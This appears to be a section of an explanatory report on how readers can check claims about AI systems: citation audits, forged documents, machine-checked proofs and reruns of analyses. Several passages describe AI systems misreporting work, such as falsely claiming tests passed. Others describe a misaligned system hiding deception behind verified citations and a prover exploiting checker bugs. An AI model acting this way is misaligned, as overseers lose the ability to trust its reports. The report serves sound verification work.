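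For part of METR's assessment, Anthropic could commit to its internal benchmark scores and prove that a published formula, applied to them, gives an acceleration of 1.9. The proof would not show that the scores were genuine or complete, so METR would first have to inspect and sign them. Readers would then have to trust METR about the data but not about the calculation. Such a proof could not cover what METR learned from the fifteen interviews or how it weighed evidence it thought was open to several interpretations.

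## Whether cited documents are real and say what is claimed

Most claims in the panel's report need no cryptography, because they simply cite a document. Suppose the claim that the developer promised to report test results accurately links to a policy on the developer's website. The citation could fail in four ways:

- The policy does not exist, because the AI system that helped the panel made up its title and link.
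- The policy exists but does not support the claim. It might be about how the company stores customer data.
- The policy supports a weaker claim. The developer might have written only that it "aims to" report results accurately.
- The policy is a forgery that somebody made to look like the developer's.

A reader may be unable to recognise a good forgery without help from the developer.

### References to papers that do not exist

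A language model can write something that looks like a reference without looking anything up. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, that searched for such references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference that had an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical papers, the team's software looked up the identifier and compared the PubMed record with the details in the citing paper.

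Many mismatches have innocent causes, such as a shortened title. The team used AI to separate these from fabrications, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed and three other databases. It counted titles found under a different identifier as reference errors and titles found nowhere as fabrications.

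The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277. One in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so 56.9 evidently counts fabricated references rather than papers, and some papers had more than one.

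The system's precision was 91 percent, so about 9 of every 100 references it labelled as fabricated were not. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the audit did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, and that it excluded references without a PubMed identifier. There were about 28.5 million of these, and they could include fabrications because a model that invents a title may well give no identifier. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a different audit, not limited to biomedicine, which estimated that preprints and journals from 2025 alone contain about 146,000 hallucinated citations.

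Topaz's team could not determine who or what had invented the references. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new AI tools would have started to appear, but businesses that sell fake papers may also have contributed. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

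In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4 percent of responses, the model named a paper that was not in the databases checked. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent. Fifty of the passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, so a suitable real one may not always have existed, and declining would sometimes have been the best answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time, but most models almost never did. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 51.7 percent of the time. When it got them wrong, it typically gave the correct first author and invented the others.

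Models invent far fewer references when they can look things up. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from a list of real papers, and at most 1.2 percent of any model's citations were to papers not on the list. On the open web the rate is higher. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten AI systems and found that 5 to 18 percent did not open. They then looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to separate invented links from pages that had disappeared. Between 3 and 13 percent of all links had no archived copy and had probably never existed, though the archive misses some real pages. When three newer models could use a small program that tests links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1 percent.

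A fabricated citation can still have a working link or identifier. In an experiment in *Paper Pilot* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to cite sources even on subtopics for which it had none, and it fabricated 34 of 135 citations. In 27 of those, it attached invented authors or other details to a real identifier. One of these identifiers led to an unrelated bioinformatics paper. Checking only whether the identifier existed would have caught just the other seven.

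These failures look careless. A misaligned system trying to mislead the panel could use the same link-testing program and cite only real documents, so a report with no invented references is weak evidence of honesty.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang audited commercial AI search engines, which answer questions in prose with links to web pages. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in their answers.

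Newer tools still have the problem. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and deep-research tools, which run many searches and write a long report, and found their citations accurate 40 to 80 percent of the time. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31 percent of more than 3,000 answers, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

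The lowest recent error rate comes from the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 of these summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. They found that 11.0 percent were unsupported. Usually the pages did not mention the claim, but in 2.7 percent of cases they contradicted it. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

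Another 4.4 percent of the claims were more specific than their sources. For example, one summary gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony.

Other audits found much higher rates. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with web search and evaluated 761,495 citations. In 30.6 percent of them, the model's sentence distorted the source or had no basis in it. GPT-5 did this in 42.3 percent of its citations and a small Claude model in 12.3 percent. But only 8.0 percent of GPT-5's citations were to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question, compared with 30.1 percent for the Claude model. A reader who judged the two by the reputation of their sources would therefore prefer GPT-5, even though it misrepresented its sources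 more often.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as deep-research tools. At least 94 percent of the leading models' links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent led to a page that supported the claim. More searching made the support worse. GPT-5.4's sources supported 79 percent of its claims when it could make only 2 tool calls, such as searches, and 17 percent when it could make 150, although the links still worked and were still on topic. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. A long report with many sources can therefore look better supported than a short one when its sources actually support fewer of its claims.

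These audits' results differ partly because the researchers counted supported claims differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it, and a typical summary cited eight pages. Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with the page attached to it, as did Onweller and colleagues, which is closer to what a reader finds after clicking the link. Onweller and colleagues also counted uncertain results from their checker as failures.

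All three teams used an AI model to do the checking, since nobody could read hundreds of thousands of pages. They compared samples of its verdicts with human judgements, and in the study of Google's summaries people agreed with 98 of 100. The audits show that citations often don't support the claims they are attached to. They don't show how often the tools misinform people, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

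A tool can also exaggerate how much information a source contains on a topic. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. Experts had judged that 18 of the articles dealt with it substantially and 84 mentioned it in passing. All three tools identified the 18, but they also classified between 40 and 79 percent of the passing mentions as substantial. A citation to one of these misclassified articles would lead to a real paper that mentions the subject but contains very little information about it.

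### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI systems now run experiments and write papers about them, so the source of a number may be a file that the system produced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a public collection of 135 such papers, for which nine AI agents each worked on 15 research problems. The collection includes the agents' working files, so anyone can try to trace a number in a paper to the run that produced it.

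The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and labelled each one by hand. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that were not results. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as the result of something else, and 6 appeared nowhere. One paper gave its proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different run. After adjusting for how they had picked the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five untraceable numbers were real values in the wrong place.

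Two of the researchers independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 93.8 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.89, up from 0.75 before one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 75 percent matched. Even people with full access to the files found some of these decisions hard.

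An AI checker, Claude Opus 5.5, did worse. It received the same instructions as the human labellers, the passage around each number, and the three file entries that matched it best. It accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, all of them real values from the wrong place, and rejected all six that appeared nowhere.

Six is a small sample, but there is a good reason to expect this pattern. Someone checking a number should find no matching source if it was invented, but if it was misplaced, they will find a genuine entry, often from the same project and with a similar label. To reject that entry, they have to know exactly which experiment the sentence describes and notice that the entry belongs to a different one.

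Searching the files for the number alone hardly helps. That test accepted 87 to 95 percent of the untraceable numbers, and it would also accept most invented ones because the files contain so many values. When the researchers slightly altered real numbers, 88 percent of the altered versions still appeared somewhere in the files. The estimate of four in five may therefore be too high, since an invented number that matched an unrelated entry by chance would have been counted as a real value in the wrong place.

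Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program with a stricter test. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the label in the file, then checks that slightly altered numbers would not match equally well. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and people could trace most of the rest too. A number that fails this test may well be correct, so a person needs to check it.

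The panel could make the same kind of mistake. If its script's output showed that an old version of the model misreported 12 percent of failures, and the report gave that rate for the current version, a reader who searched the output for "12 percent" would find the number and might miss the error.

### What a program can confirm

Some checks need no judgement, so an ordinary program can do them by following fixed rules. Such a program is called deterministic, which means that it always gives the same result for the same input. Anyone can read its rules, and nobody has to trust an AI system to apply them. It can check a citation as follows:

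1. It looks up the link or identifier. This confirms that something exists at that address.
2. It compares the title, authors and date with the official record. This catches a real identifier attached to an invented paper.
3. It searches the document for the quoted words. This confirms that they appear there in that order.

The program must be able to open the document, though. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the AI agent Codex to find the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. It found 42 on the open web and 82 after a researcher logged in to a university library. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a phrase search will miss. Rao and colleagues could not classify 10 to 20 percent of links automatically, mostly because sites blocked their program or required payment. When they tried a sample of these links in a real browser, 89 percent led to pages that existed. A checker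 should therefore be able to report that it could not check a source, since treating every such source as fake would reject many good ones.

An exact quotation can still mislead. A report could quote the words "report test results accurately" from the developer's policy and omit the preceding words, "we aim to". A program checking the quotation against the policy would find an exact match. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim requires understanding both, which so far only a person or an AI model can do.

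Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tried to make this step easier to audit. Their system asks AI models from different companies narrow questions about each claim, stores every answer, and combines the answers with a deterministic formula. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. The models' readings can still vary between runs, and the models may share errors.

On a public test of 29,320 claims, each paired with a source text, a system that checks claims against sources accepted 81.9 percent of supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of unsupported ones. The average of the two rates, about 79.5 percent, matched the best published result. On a set of expert questions, the system scored only 60 percent, where guessing would score 50. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they published its verdicts so that others can recompute the score.

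Suppose 4 of the panel's 40 claims were unsupported and the system performed as it did on the test. It would flag about three of those four, along with six or seven supported claims. Someone would read about ten passages instead of 40, and one unsupported claim would probably get through.

The system was much more reliable on easy cases. When two of its models confidently agreed that a source supported a claim, they were right 98.7 percent of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also got better results by combining methods. Of the 52 numbers that both their program and Claude accepted, 51 were traceable.

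The panel can greatly shorten the remaining reading by requiring the AI system to quote the passage it relies on for each claim. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the cited document, and a person then needs to read only that passage and the text around it. This makes bad citations easier to catch if someone checks, but it does not reveal what the AI system left out of the report.

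### Forged documents

A forged document can pass all of these checks. It exists, its details match, and it contains the quoted words.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that the operators also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know its purpose. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. OpenAI also described an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalists. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under their names, so a citation to one of these articles would have pointed to a real page at a real outlet.

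AI systems can pass such material on. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, showed AI models false documents in 60 invented scenarios and asked whether to include each one in a summary for the user. The 19 models, which are now old, passed on 62 to 98 percent of the documents. When they also saw a fact-check and a warning about the source, no model passed on more than 32 percent, and several passed on none. Schlichtkrull supplied the fact-checks and warnings, so the experiment shows that models can use such information, but not that they would find it.

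Even a page that isn't meant to deceive may have been written by AI. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study in which a detector flagged as AI-generated about 16 percent of the pages that AI search tools had used as sources. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but a reader who treats such a page as independent evidence may be trusting another AI system without knowing it.

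A digital signature is the strongest protection against forgery. The issuer signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Changing a single character makes the check fail. But a signature does not show that the contents are true, and someone who steals the secret key can sign forgeries. The reader has to get the public key from the issuer, because an AI system that supplied a forged document could supply a matching key too. Signatures also depend on sound cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses.

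Leaked documents seldom carry a digital signature, but many mail servers automatically sign the emails they send. An expert with the original file can sometimes use that signature to confirm that a leaked email left the sender's server in its present form, which is impossible with a screenshot. A missing signature proves little about whether a document is real, since most genuine documents have none.

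Archives can preserve evidence that a publisher later removes. If the developer quietly deleted its promise, the panel could point to a dated copy in the Wayback Machine. The copy would show what the website contained on that date, but not who wrote it or whether it was forged. The panel could also publish a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each document it cites. Readers could then check whether their copy was the one the panel had used.

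The simplest way to check a public record is to ask the body that issued it. A court, company registry or statistics office can confirm that a document matches its own records. Readers should find the issuer's website themselves, because a link in the report could lead to a convincing fake.

This works badly for leaks, because the document often embarrasses the body that could confirm it. A government would probably deny a damaging document whether or not it was real, so its denial is weak evidence of forgery. Someone else who received the document at the time could confirm it, if their copy did not come from the same leak. Until someone does, the panel should treat claims that rest on the document as unsupported, even though that means leaving out some genuine leaks.

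## What re-running an analysis or machine-checking a proof establishes

A genuine document can still report a wrong result, so readers may want to repeat the work behind it, and computers can do much of this. Anyone can rerun the panel's script, and a program called a proof checker can go through a formal proof step by step and reject it if any step is invalid. But neither check shows that the script measures misreporting or that a theorem means what its name suggests. Someone has to read the script or the theorem's statement to find that out.

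### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mathematicians writing for each other leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Writing one used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean, the most popular proof language among mathematicians.

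When a proof passes a machine check, its statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the files, but those definitions may be wrong. Suppose an AI system produces a formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The final statement looks right, but earlier the file defines a prime as a number above 1 for which *some* divisor is 1 or the number itself, when it should be *every* divisor. In Lean, this mistake could be a single symbol, ∃ instead of ∀. Since 1 divides everything, all numbers above 1 now count as prime, including 9. Any even number *n* above 2 is then the sum of two such "primes", 2 and *n* − 2. The checker correctly accepts this proof because it is valid under the file's definition, but Goldbach's conjecture remains unproved.

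Some mistakes in a statement do get caught. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and the checker would reject any attempted proof. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

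### The Unique Games Conjecture

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which every variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each rule links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by picking a value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture, now a theorem, is that when a few rules may have to fail, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which almost none can. Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it is therefore NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods on many optimization problems.

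A reader who wants to confirm the formal statement has to look up its definitions of "rule", "nearly all" and "NP-hard". A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. If the definition mistakenly omitted the speed requirement, the translation could solve the original problem, however long that took, and output a puzzle with the matching answer. The resulting theorem would be true and easy to prove, but it would have no bearing on how hard the puzzles are.

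OpenAI released the proof with hundreds of other mathematics papers, and the Lean code that came with them does not always cover the main result. According to the Xena Project, in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who heard only that the code had passed could easily believe that a computer had confirmed the whole paper. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes checking all of the release's Lean proofs for consistency without understanding any of them.

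A paper and its Lean code can also prove the same theorem in different ways. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In their view, the formal proof does not correspond to the written one, so a successful check of the formal proof may provide no evidence that the written one is correct. A reader could then rely on the theorem but not on the paper's explanation of why it holds.

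### Twenty-four lines out of 17.5 million

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the other zeros have a real part of ½. If true, this would limit how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate.

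On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files with about 17.5 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge chose not to publish a written version with it. Nobody had read it through, but a person needs to read only 24 lines to confirm what it proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reproduces them. Nineteen lines state the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it, and the other five list the axioms.

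The formal statement of the original Riemann hypothesis is roughly that every complex number at which zeta is zero has a real part of ½, with one clause that exempts the negative even numbers and another that exempts 1. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since −2 would be a counterexample. The clause about 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Zeta has no value at 1, so the definition assigns one, about −0.977. The first formal version lacked this clause, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false whether or not Riemann was right. Because the value is not 0, the clause changes nothing, but specialists had overlooked the question in a statement only a line long.

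The 24 lines also rely on definitions from Mathlib, such as that of the zeta function. Mathlib is a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Experts had vetted its statement of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to suit their argument. RSA-896 was a good test for the same reason.

Other theorems need far more reading. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is still open, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library lacks some of the concepts. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups,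 the 26 exceptions on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is reasonable evidence, since a badly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false, but it is less help against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

### Checking the proof and the checker

By the day after Alpöge's release, the developers and users of Lean had confirmed the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how:

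1. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file, a plain record of the proof with no program in it that could interfere with the checks.
2. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
3. Lean's own checker and several others, in different programming languages, went through the exported proof and accepted it.

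The comparison in the second step guards against a file that displays one statement and proves another. People also have to check for what Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, calls "cheats", such as extra axioms. An axiom needs no proof, so an author who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. Lean's Comparator tool therefore takes a list of permitted axioms along with the statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

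Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so the AI that had helped write the proof also helped check it. This is less of a concern because the checkers are ordinary programs, the scripts are public, and other people got the same result on their own machines. The size of the files is a bigger obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to use a 96-core machine with 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him. Checking such a proof takes far fewer resources than finding it, but most people still could not do it at home. Rubinstein used his university's servers. Borrowing a computer from the company that made the claim, as Buzzard did, weakens the check.

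All this assumes that the checker works. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks every proof, and the kernel has had bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of a false statement, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of that proof being reported.

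AI systems had become good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a system told to prove a theorem might exploit one because that was easier. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked. Lean's manual nevertheless classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious code, along with programs written to mislead the user.

One defence is to use several checkers. Breitner counts 36 for Lean, and a false proof would have to get past every one the reader runs. Different people wrote them in different languages, so they are less likely to share a bug than AI models trained on similar text are to share a mistake. The other defence is a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner had just finished one, con-leche, which was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Someone could still doubt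 the proof about con-leche, or the set theory it relies on, but a doubt about set theory would extend to nearly all of mathematics.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, several readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. People could read Masullo's proof but could not rely on it. Experts had full confidence in Alpöge's within a day, even though nobody could read it.

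However, they did not understand the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said (quoted in McBurnett). Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a text version existed but was about 60,000 pages long, and that the 250,000 pages Alpöge had first mentioned were a joke.

People came to understand the proof piece by piece, and much of the work again involved AI. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) describes how volunteers cut the code by about a fifth in a few days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. The rewritten proof passed the same kinds of checks the next day. Progress then slowed, and by the morning of 27 November more than 2,000 further changes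 had reduced the number of definitions and lemmas behind the theorem by only 1.5 percent.

Shorter code does not explain why the proof works, so others mapped its argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components and finds that nearly all of the difficulty lies in one estimate. Prime numbers enter the argument through a weighted sum, and the estimate limits that sum's growth over long stretches. A zero in the wrong place would make the sum grow faster than the estimate allows, so no such zero can exist.

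The second half of that argument is classical enough for specialists to follow. The estimate is the hard part. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from the estimate, but derives the estimate from thirteen further statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also relies on the Lean proof for the crucial bound. On 1 December, Jack Thorne explained the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). So after two weeks, experts could explain how the estimate leads to the theorem, but they still relied on the computer for the estimate.

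The Unique Games proof came with a paper, which gave experts a better start. Aaronson reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, could soon say that the proof used a completely new construction. But most of the papers in OpenAI's release were hard to read even for experts, according to a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One reader got a better-written version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for it. Such a rewrite is useful for learning the idea, but the Lean check does not cover it.

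In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) asked whether a proof that no person can survey (read through and grasp) gives mathematical knowledge. He thought that anyone who accepted the theorem had to change their idea of proof, because part of the evidence was an experiment, the computer run, which made knowledge of the theorem more like knowledge in physics.

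On that view, mathematicians know the Riemann hypothesis partly by experiment, although it is a very good experiment that dozens of people have repeated with different instruments. Hardwig's physicists knew much less about each other's work. This kind of knowledge is enough for anchoring, because a person who relies on a theorem needs it to be true and seldom needs to know why. Mathematicians also want an explanation, since the ideas in a proof help them prove other things. An explanation would also give them another chance to notice if a formal statement didn't mean what they thought.

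### Three ways to repeat an analysis

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. Rerunning a data analysis confirms much less, only that the code produces the reported output from the data. This rules out invented results and copying errors, but not mistakes in the code, which recur on every run.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90 percent of national income had average growth of −0.1 percent. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the original spreadsheet for their 2013 paper, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* Recalculating it would have given −0.1 percent again, but by reading the formulas they found one that left out five countries. The analysis had also excluded some years of data and given each country equal weight, so one bad year in New Zealand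 counted as much as 19 years in Britain. After they changed all three, the average was 2.2 percent.

The missing countries were an error, but the weighting was a defensible choice. Finding such choices takes a second kind of repetition, in which someone else analyzes the same data afresh to answer the same question, preferably without seeing the first code. If the results agree, they probably don't depend on a slip or on one person's habits. But both analyses could still be wrong if the data are unrepresentative or badly measured.

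The third kind is to gather new data and test whether the finding holds beyond the original sample. It is the most expensive of the three, so people do it least. It can fail even if the original work was sound, because the world may have changed or the new sample may be too small.

AI-written research needs at least the first kind. *Into the Unknown*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories, examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114 (84 percent). Reading only the final manuscript missed defects. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could identify the misplaced numbers in AI-written papers only by tracing them in the working files. A paper summarizes work done elsewhere, and if an AI system did that work, the summary is only that system's account of what happened. Readers therefore need the code, the data and the record of each run, and someone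 has to compare these with the text.

### One dataset, many results

Honest and competent analysts can get different answers from the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

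The teams differed in their statistical models and in what they adjusted for, such as a player's position or league. Adjusting for position seems sensible because defenders commit more fouls than forwards. But if a manager's prejudice affects who plays in defence, the adjustment could hide part of the effect being studied. Experts can disagree about whether to adjust for position, and they can't settle it from the data alone.

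In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' statistical models showed a significant reduction, about a sixth showed a significant increase, and the rest showed no clear effect. Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the results.

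Anyone who reran the code of two teams with opposite answers would have reproduced both answers exactly. A successful rerun is therefore no reason to prefer one defensible analysis to another. It would be more informative to run every reasonable combination of choices and publish the whole range of results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. AI systems make this much faster than it was when each analysis took a team several weeks. They also make it easy to try hundreds of combinations and report only a favourable one.

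### What the panel's script can show

Suppose the panel's script finds 187 false reports in 1,000 programming tasks, and the panel publishes the script and the model's saved replies. If a reader reruns the script on those replies and also gets 187, this shows that the panel did not make up the number.

The number may still be wrong. Suppose the script counts a false report whenever the test log shows a failure and the model's reply contains the words "tests passed". It would count the honest reply "only 3 of 12 tests passed" as false, and it would miss the reply "everything works now" when nothing works. This is the Goldbach mistake again, since the script applies its definition correctly but the definition doesn't match what people mean by misreporting. Rerunning the script would not reveal the mistake. A second team that read the same replies and wrote its own test probably would, because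 the two sets of labels would disagree. If the team instead ran the panel's script on new tasks, it would repeat the flaw, and a similar result would look like confirmation.

Even a script that labels every reply correctly involves choices. Suppose the model's programs failed their tests in 550 of the 1,000 tasks, and that 60 of the 187 false reports were hedged, such as "the tests should pass now". The panel could count these or leave them out, and it could divide by all the tasks or only by the failures:

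| | Share of all tasks | Share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hedged reports | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| Leaving them out | 12.7% | 23.1% |

Each of the four rates correctly answers a slightly different question. A critic could quote the highest and the developer the lowest, and both could invite readers to check the figure by rerunning the code.

The script also treats the test log as correct. If a faulty test rejected a working program, the model's report that the program worked may have been correct. If a technical fault kept the log from reaching the model, the reply was a guess, which is careless but different from misreporting a result the model had received. Someone would have to read individual cases to tell which of these happened. The panel can make this easier by publishing each reply next to its log and the script's label, so that readers who don't program can judge from a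 few cases whether "false report" is a fair description.

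## Whether people check, and how well

The panel can print every reply beside its test log, but this protects readers only if somebody reads the logs. People often don't check evidence even when they can, and those who do may still misjudge it.

### How often people open a source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app record it. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18 percent produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1 percent of their visits to a page with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

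These figures don't show that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, which a short answer may settle. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The gap in clicks remained, though there may be other differences they could not adjust for. They also counted clicks only on the first three sources, and a phone may show no sources until the user taps a button. But even if the true rate of clicks on sources were several times higher, most readers would not open the cited pages.

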